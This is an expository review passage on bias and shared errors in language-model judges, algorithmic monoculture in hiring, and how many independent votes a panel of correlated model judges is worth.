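where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities the two models give to option $o$ on question $x$. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, imagines two independent models with the same average probabilities of being right, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With four options per question,

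$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{3}$$

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models are each 70% accurate and always put all their probability on one option. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they agree on 70% of questions, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. CAPA counts two different wrong answers, such as B and C, as disagreement, whereas an older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement.

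Because CAPA uses probabilities, it depends on how confident the models are as well as how alike they are. For example, two identical models that give the right option 70% and each of three wrong options 10% on every question have an observed agreement of 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.52, so their CAPA is 0.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each of nine judges. Each judge then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key, and a model's score from that judge was the share marked right.

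Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this could be legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely similarity and score are related after removing the part of each that accuracy predicts. They also fitted a regression that estimates the separate effects of similarity and accuracy on the score.

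| Judge | Partial correlation | Effect of similarity | Effect of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

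The relationship remained significant for all nine judges but was generally weaker for the larger ones, whose scores followed accuracy more closely. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% correct against 41%.

A judge could produce this pattern without favoring any author or style. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models' answers right whenever they match its own. Two models each answer 60 of those 70 correctly and get everything else wrong. On the 30 questions that the judge gets wrong, one model gives the same wrong answer as the judge 20 times and the other 5 times. The judge gives the first model 80 points and the second 65, although both answered 60 questions correctly.

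Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which they call an open problem. The analysis also controls for accuracy but not for family, and the data include siblings of the judges. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, is related to its judge and likely to resemble it. Models that give similar answers may also explain them in similar words, so predictability could account for part of the result.

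One of Roytburg's checks suggests that shared mistakes don't fully explain the favoritism either. The results held when the team used only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. A shared mistake can't explain why a judge prefers one version of that mistake to another.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's average similarity to models in its group from other developers, so that models derived from one another would not inflate the result. More accurate models had more similar errors. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

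Because CAPA uses probabilities, more confident models can get higher similarity scores. But other measures showed consistent trends, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) later confirmed the result without using probabilities. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture.

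Some of this convergence may come from the tests. The later study notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may choose them independently. If a test's answer key is wrong, the best models will also appear to share a mistake when they all give the right answer.

Shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate how similar the models' reasoning is, because forecasters tend to miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Two forecasters that gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no knowledge in common.

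If capable models are converging, judges from unrelated companies may increasingly accept the same wrong answers. But convergence doesn't necessarily mean that favoritism is growing, because the larger judges in Goel's experiment gave more weight to accuracy, which counteracts favoritism.

### Style against agreement

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* comes closest to testing the explanations against each other. Five judges compared pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer included the chosen option and the reasoning for it. The study focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. In these pairs, the judges' preference for their own answers correlated at 0.63 with their tendency to identify those answers as their own.

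Replacing two words of the judge's reasoning with synonyms made the judge less likely both to recognize its own answer and to prefer it. The change had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and people rated the original and altered versions as equal in quality. The wording therefore especially affected the model that wrote it. But an unexpected synonym also makes a text less predictable to that model, so recognition and predictability explain the result equally well.

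Next, the researchers had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Both self-preference and apparent recognition rose, although self-preference should have fallen further if style were its only cause. The researchers conclude that when the judges could no longer tell the answers apart by style, they relied on which answer they agreed with.

This complicates the evidence for recognition. A judge asked which of two answers it wrote may pick the one it agrees with. The correlation between recognition and self-preference would then partly reflect agreement, which affects both. The paraphrase could also have weakened the rival's argument, giving the judge a legitimate reason to prefer its own answer.

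In a final experiment, the researchers tested whether style or agreement had more influence on a judge's choice. They paired the judge's chosen option with reasoning written by its rival, and the rival's option with reasoning written by the judge. The three larger models, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the rival's correct option. The two smaller ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, became more likely to stick with their own wrong option. Familiar reasoning could therefore outweigh agreement in the larger models, unless those models wrote more convincing reasoning. Giving the same pairs to outside judges would help distinguish between these explanations.

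### Separating kinship from resemblance

The experiments support resemblance more than recognition of an author as an explanation for the favoritism. Wording and agreement both seem to matter, and how much each matters probably depends on the task. Style can have little effect when a judge marks a short factual answer, as can shared mistakes when it compares two correct solutions or two pieces of creative writing.

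Judges can favor models that share none of their weights. In the preference leakage experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini both had Mistral students, and the two judges disagreed in the direction that favored their own students. It is less clear whether kinship has an effect of its own. *Who Judges Matters* still found a family effect after accounting for predictability, but that effect could come from shared beliefs or from features of style that perplexity doesn't capture.

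A fairer test would have a judge compare a related model trained to write like an unrelated one with an unrelated model trained to write like the judge. For example, researchers could fine-tune a small Llama base model on GPT-4o's answers and a Mistral base model on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B and several unrelated judges would then compare the two fine-tuned models. If the Llama judge favored the Llama model more than the other judges did, that would point to kinship through weights, while extra favor for the Mistral model would point to resemblance.

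To separate style from shared mistakes, both students could write explanations for the same wrong answer, so that agreement with the answer could not account for the judge's preference. The researchers could then compare only explanations that were equally predictable to the judge. If the Llama judge still favored its sibling's explanations more than the outside judges did, neither predictability nor a shared mistake would be enough to explain the preference.

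## Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization

A judge's bias matters more when many decision makers rely on the same judge. If twenty publishers screen manuscripts with twenty unrelated judges, a manuscript that one judge underrates may still do well with the others. If all twenty use the same judge, its errors and favoritism affect every decision. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in hiring, and mostly with algorithms other than language models.

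### An arrangement and a result

Algorithmic monoculture is the shared use of one algorithm or of closely related ones. Outcome homogenization occurs when the same people or items receive the same outcome from many decision makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied the strictest form of monoculture, where everyone uses one algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the term to algorithms built from shared parts, such as the same training data, and introduced the idea of outcome homogenization.

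Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization can each occur without the other. Hiring managers who have never used an algorithm may reject the same applicants because their companies have the same needs or because the managers share the same prejudices. Conversely, a shared algorithm need not treat a person the same way everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that it can score how well a candidate fits each firm, or include some randomness. Even firms that share a single ranking can't all act on it the same way, because only one of them can hire the top candidate.

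### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

Critics often compare algorithmic monoculture to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

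For a small example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. One of the paper's formulas for ranking errors, the Mallows model, gives a ranking $\pi$ the probability

$$P(\pi) = \frac{\phi^{-d(\pi)}}{Z}$$

where $d(\pi)$ is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, $\phi$ is the accuracy, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\phi = 2$, each additional misordered pair halves a ranking's probability, and the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. Let that be the accuracy of each firm's own evaluator, and let the shared algorithm have $\phi = 2.2$, which puts the best candidate first 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

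| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.207 | 6.135 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 6.408 | 6.194 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each gets 6.194, less than the 6.207 each would get if both used their own rankings.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. Sharing the more accurate ranking raises the average value of the first hire from 7.14 to 7.39 but lowers that of the second from 5.27 to 5.00. When the firms rank separately, their first choices differ 57% of the time, and in those cases the second firm gets its first choice. When they share a ranking, the second firm always gets its second choice.

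In this example, the loss is only 0.2% and occurs only if the shared algorithm's accuracy is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better with its own ranking. Above that range, both firms do better sharing the algorithm than they would if both ranked separately. The total is highest, at 12.54, when exactly one firm uses the algorithm, because the two hires are then based on different information and one benefits from the better ranking.

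Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the paradox arises under two conditions, provided that rankings improve smoothly with accuracy and approach the true order:

- Preference for the first position: when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still worth more on average than its second. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the values of the first two candidates in one ranking and $\sigma_1$ is the value of the first in the other.
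- Preference for weaker competition: the firm that hires second does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the private evaluators are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that each firm will prefer regardless of what its rival does. But when both firms use it, both are worse off than if neither had.

The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other kinds of error may not. When firms rank three candidates by noisy scores, the conditions hold if the noise is Gaussian or Laplace. With fifteen candidates, Laplace noise can violate the first condition, so that a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place by a weighted draw from the remaining candidates, sharing a ranking has no effect apart from the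 ranking's accuracy.

The paper's numerical examples also show small losses. In one with Gaussian noise, sharing lowered the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell from about 0.552 to 0.551.

### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on the damage. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) Their model allows any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. The price of anarchy compares the best combination of choices with the worst equilibrium, a situation in which no firm can gain by changing its ranking method alone:

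$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{total value of hires under the best combination}}{\text{total value of hires in the worst equilibrium}}$$

In the example above, this is 12.54 / 12.39, or about 1.01. The paper proves that it never exceeds 2, so firms that choose freely always get at least half of the best possible total.

The proof starts with the people the firms would hire under the best combination of rankings. In the equilibrium, other firms may hire some of them before the intended firm's turn. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium reaches half because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the value comes from people who would still be available. Each firm could then switch to its ranking from the best combination and expect at least as much value as it gets from those people there. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so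 together the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

An example with many firms and a huge pool of candidates shows that the bound can't be lowered. One candidate is worth 1, another slightly less, and everyone else nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first but orders the rest at random. Another puts both valuable candidates near the top, in random places. If all the firms used the second ranking, they would hire both. But each firm prefers the first ranking, which gives it the best candidate if it happens to hire first, so the other valuable candidate almost certainly goes unhired.

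Kleinberg and colleagues call the result reassuring, although losing half of the value would be a serious loss. The guarantee also has conditions. No candidate can have a negative value, and for any two candidates, the correct order must be at least as likely as the reverse, whatever the positions of the others. A ranking that systematically underrates some people breaks this rule. If the correct order is only guaranteed to be at least $1-\delta$ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes

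$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}$$

which is about 2.6 for $\delta = 0.2$ and 5 for $\delta = 0.5$. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The guarantee is therefore weakest for biased algorithms, which are the ones that worry critics most.

### Measuring homogenization

These results concern the quality of the firms' hires. To measure what happens to the people being judged, Bommasani and colleagues compare how often someone fails everywhere with how often independent systems would produce that result:

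$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails a person}) \times \dots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails a person})}$$

Suppose three systems each err on 10% of people. If their errors were independent, all three would err on 0.1% of people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three err on 2% of people instead, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 20. Independent errors would give a ratio of 1.

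The highest possible ratio depends on how often the systems fail. Three identical systems have a ratio of 100 if each fails 10% of people, but only 4 if each fails half. This makes ratios hard to compare across settings with different failure rates.

A failure can be either an error or a rejection. If rejections count as failures, a high ratio may arise because employers independently and correctly reject the same unqualified person. The paper gives the example of someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam.

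The researchers also define a version for groups, which can miss what happens to individuals. Suppose two systems each judge four people, two from each of two groups, and both systems fail the same one person in each group. Both systems fail the same half of the people, twice the quarter expected if their failures were independent, so the individual ratio is 2. But each system fails half of each group, the same as its overall failure rate, so the group ratio is 1 and an audit that compared only the groups would find nothing wrong.

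### What shared data and shared models did

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to fail the same people more often. They first tested the effect of sharing training data, counting a wrong prediction as a failure. One dataset was a US Census survey, from which separate models predicted whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty threshold. Another contained 1,000 German credit contracts. They compared training the models for different tasks on the same records with training them on different records from the same dataset.

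Sharing records generally increased homogenization but left the models' error rates almost unchanged, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In some comparisons, though, the models with separate records were just as homogeneous or more so. Few people fail every model, so small changes in training can change the homogenization ratio considerably. In the census data, homogenization was higher for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratios stayed near 1.

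The researchers then tested foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. In the image experiments, they used photographs of celebrities to build one model that detects earrings and another that detects necklaces. Contrary to their hypothesis, models trained from scratch were more homogeneous than models adapted from CLIP, a shared foundation model for images and text. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training made models adapted from it less likely to do so.

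Among the models that shared CLIP, training only a simple classifier on CLIP's output produced more homogenization than fine-tuning all the weights.

The language experiments adapted RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to four tasks such as classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. Leaving its weights unchanged again produced the most homogenization. Two other methods had similar results, although one changed every weight and the other left 99.92% of them unchanged, so how many weights the models share doesn't predict homogenization well. Each task used different texts, so the researchers could compare only groups. They also didn't compare these models with ones that had no shared ancestor.

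These experiments are evidence that a common ancestor can increase homogenization, but not that it always does. They used small classifiers, so they can't show how often today's language models fail on the same texts.

### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for homogenization in real hiring decisions. It used records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

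The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model (not a language model) to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The models recommended an average of 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers made the final decisions, but a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so the researchers treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection.

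Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. For every number of applications, the observed rate was significantly higher than a more exact baseline calculated from the rejection rates of the positions involved.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position.

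Part of the explanation is that the employers shared information as well as a vendor. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone at several companies. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer. Someone who applied to two positions that used the same model would get the same score for both, though this rarely happened.

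The researchers had no independent measure of the applicants' abilities. Some people may have been less suitable for all the jobs they applied for, in which case even unrelated employers would have rejected the same people more often than expected by chance.

The researchers compared the pymetrics data with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In the experiment, the rate of rejection everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers see this as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralized algorithmic screening. But Kline, Rose and Walters deliberately made their résumés about equally appealing, so employers had little difference in quality to agree on. Real applicants differ much more, and the comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess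 came from the shared vendor.

The researchers also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They sampled 1,000 applicants and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Each of the 939 got recommendations from at least 52 models, about 11%.

Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers also considered a more realistic range. For each person, they included every model that had screened anyone who shared a model with that person. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's range. The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Since 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, the figure of 25 depends on very few applicants.

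The data also contained racial disparities that were not visible in the overall figures. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. US guidelines may prompt an investigation when the ratio of these rates is below 0.8, and here it was 0.90. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the ratio was below 0.8 and the disparity against Black applicants was significant. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The researchers had no data from other vendors, so they couldn't determine whether using several vendors would have reduced the disparities.

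### Does monoculture shut more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the dangers of monoculture. They mainly compare it with polyculture, in which each firm uses a different algorithm. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that showed how sharing a ranking can backfire.

The most prominent objection to monoculture is that it excludes some people from every opportunity. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both studies by Bommasani and colleagues, has developed this objection with several co-authors. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats monoculture as a severe bottleneck and cites an argument by Creel and Hellman that systemic exclusion is unfair even if the decisions are accurate overall. On this view, one rejection may do little harm, but rejection by every employer can keep a person from taking part in society as an equal.

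Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs limits how many people get one. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Under monoculture, the person the first firm ranks second can still get the next job.

This reply doesn't apply directly to the pymetrics results, because the models could recommend any number of applicants. Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing a screening stage is worth little unless it changes who gets hired, though they accept that an interview can bring practice and confidence. If they are right, the finding that 4% received no recommendation from ten positions may still be evidence that monoculture concentrated rejection on certain people, but it isn't evidence that monoculture left more people unemployed.

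The reply is also weaker where nothing limits the number of favorable or unfavorable outcomes. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor if every jury used the same ranking. They expect competition to limit this, because viewers would lose interest in ceremonies with identical winners. Judging texts also has no such limit, since any number of leaderboards can put the same model first and any number of filters can reject the same text. Competition may create less variety there, because developers often want a common judge to compare results.

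A second version of the objection is that one algorithm seems much more likely to be biased against a group than ninety algorithms are to share that bias. But under polyculture, a person can miss out without coming last in any ranking. Someone whom every firm ranks second will be left out if each firm hires a different first choice. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. A given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, so the chance is one third in both cases.

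Whether monoculture or polyculture is more likely to exclude an entire group depends on how the algorithms are biased. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm does this, only polyculture can exclude a whole group. These models can't show which case is more realistic, which is an empirical question. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm produces all the outcomes. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since outside researchers found the disparities in a single vendor's records, but only after they obtained the data and analyzed each position separately.

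Critics can also object that monoculture leaves some people with no chance, while polyculture gives more people some chance. Hedden and Raghavan respond that a shared algorithm can change or include randomness, and that equal chances are not always fair when some candidates are better qualified. If fairness required chances of 90% and 10% for two candidates, a system that gave them 100% and 0% would be closer to that ideal than one that gave each 50%.

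Another concern is that the same people will lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan show that this can happen under polyculture too. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the following year, B is left out again. Under a shared ranking, the person left out changes whenever the person ranked last changes. But this helps only if the ranking responds to changes in the candidates, and pymetrics reused the same game results for almost a year.

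### Effort and gaming

Monoculture might also leave people with too little control over their prospects. Someone rejected by one firm can usually improve their application before trying the next, but not if every firm uses the same stored score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as their education. They also note that polyculture rewards people who can send many applications, and those people tend to be wealthier.

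The vendor pymetrics came close to the worst case, which their reply treats as a caricature. Its applicants could not replay the games for 330 days, so they had little chance to learn from a rejection. But the vendor chose that waiting period, and a shared system could let people try again sooner.

The opposite concern is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, a trick that raises a candidate's score without improving the candidate would work at all of them. Under polyculture, the same trick might work at only one firm, while real improvement would help everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan respond that a candidate might still prefer to game one firm's algorithm if the trick raises their chances there enough. They suggest combining many algorithms into an ensemble. If the ensemble averaged their scores, a trick that worked on only one of them would have little effect.

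### Combining information

Hedden and Raghavan find more merit in the objection that monoculture wastes information. Separate evaluators notice different things, so a good candidate whom one firm overlooks may get an offer from another. In Peng and Garg's model of polyculture, each firm's score is a candidate's true value plus independent noise. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%, provided that very large errors are rare. If such errors are common enough, polyculture becomes no better than choosing at random.

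Hedden and Raghavan offer three replies. First, real evaluators don't make independent errors, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Second, firms will look for other sources of information when these give them an advantage, which is why the worst loss in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues is limited. Third, an ensemble could use all the information the separate firms have.

They tested the third reply in simulations with 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in each firm's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5. The ensemble, which averaged all the firms' estimates, chose slightly better candidates than polyculture did, and an ordinary shared algorithm chose the worst of the three. The ensemble's advantage comes from averaging. If ten estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their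 average has a standard deviation of about 0.16.

The simulations assume independent errors, which the first reply calls unrealistic. If the errors of every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.37, and polyculture would also lose much of its advantage. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that an ensemble may also be impractical, because someone would have to collect every firm's separate judgment of every candidate. Ensembles are much easier to build with language models, since an evaluator can run several judges on the same text, but the benefit still depends on how independent the judges' errors are.

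### Discovering overlooked candidates

Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection is that a system that always chooses what currently looks best may never collect the evidence that it was wrong about an alternative. For example, a hiring platform may stop showing someone's profile if the first few recruiters ignore it, and so never get evidence that the person was a strong candidate. Other researchers have hardly developed this objection.

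Hedden and Raghavan compare monoculture and polyculture in a model where people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture, everyone sees the same record, so a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. Separate groups see separate records under polyculture, so one group may keep trying an option that another has given up on. They prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to leave society without the evidence to identify the better option.

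They give several reasons why the problem may be smaller in practice. Large platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately try options they are less sure about. Users also have different tastes, and some ignore recommendations, which produces new information without any planning. In hiring, firms can't all choose the same person, so some have to try candidates further down the list.

Even with that last restriction, polyculture kept its advantage in their simulations, which followed 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Separate algorithms still produced better hires than an ordinary shared algorithm and left fewer candidates misclassified at the end. An ensemble that started with all the firms' information produced the best hires and misclassified about as many candidates as polyculture did.

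## How independent different language models are

The case for using several algorithms instead of one depends on them making different mistakes. Someone using a language model can add another model from the same family, add a model from another developer, or use a mixed panel. On questions with definite answers, the models in all three arrangements have been less independent than their number suggests. In one set of tests, nine judges from seven developers provided about as much information as two independent judges would have.

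Two models agree whenever both are right, so agreement alone is a poor measure of dependence. The similarity measure CAPA corrects for this, but a simpler method is to look only at questions that both models get wrong.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* applied this simpler method to data from two public leaderboards. It used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 from Stanford University's Helm. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time.

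Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the rate of agreement expected by chance to 12.7%, but the models agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

The researchers then used a regression to separate the effects of a shared company, a shared base architecture and accuracy. The last three rows of the table show how many percentage points each added to the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer.

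| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Switching developers made little difference on Helm, where many of the models are commercial. Two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often, while high accuracy in both models added six times as much. The difference was larger on Hugging Face, where two models with the same company and architecture agreed about 14 points more often than an unrelated pair. Even there, unrelated models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times the chance rate.

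Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so in 97% of such cases. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, did so in 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

### What shared mistakes do to grading and hiring

The researchers also used the most accurate model from each company as an answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong, so even a perfect model would score only 80% with a judge that is 80% accurate.

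In a hiring study, 20 models from five companies, the newest released in late 2024, rated how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, several employers with the same job description each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When the employers picked their models at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If 20 employers had instead chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received none ($0.75^{20}$). If all the employers had used one model's ranking, 75% would have received none, because the same quarter of applicants would have received every interview.

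Using different models prevented most, but far from all, of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Restricting employers to one company's models, or to the newest model from each company, increased exclusion only slightly. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

In a further simulation, 30 employers each hired one person, and applicants could accept only one offer. To judge the quality of the hires, the researchers rated some of the résumés by hand. Among the arrangements that used language models, a single shared model led to the worst hires, as the theory of monoculture predicts. Using the newest model from each AI company led to the best hires. These models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

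When employers shared a model, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they preferred, because favored applicants had more offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. With a shared model, applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to be hired as those who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

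### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose $n$ judges score the same texts. Each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The error of the judges' average score then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

Averaging $m$ independent judges would give a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth, or its effective votes:

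$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one if their errors are identical. When the correlation between their errors is $r = 0.44$, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help, because the total can never exceed $1/r$, or about 2.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, it decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chose which of two explanations better fits a situation. For these three tests, 100 people had labeled each item, and the most common label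 counted as correct. In RewardBench, it chose the better of two answers, and its choice was checked against a fixed answer key.

Kohli recorded each judgment as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, and used the average correlation between judges' errors as $r$. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. Kohli checked this by dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how much of the judges' error follows a single shared pattern. On MNLI, this gave 2.16 effective votes, nearly the same as the formula's 2.18.

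| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy, at most 11% for the reliable ones.

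The best single judge matched or beat the panel, but an evaluator needs correct answers to identify that judge. A panel can still help someone who doesn't know which model to trust. On MNLI, the average judge was 67.5% accurate, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

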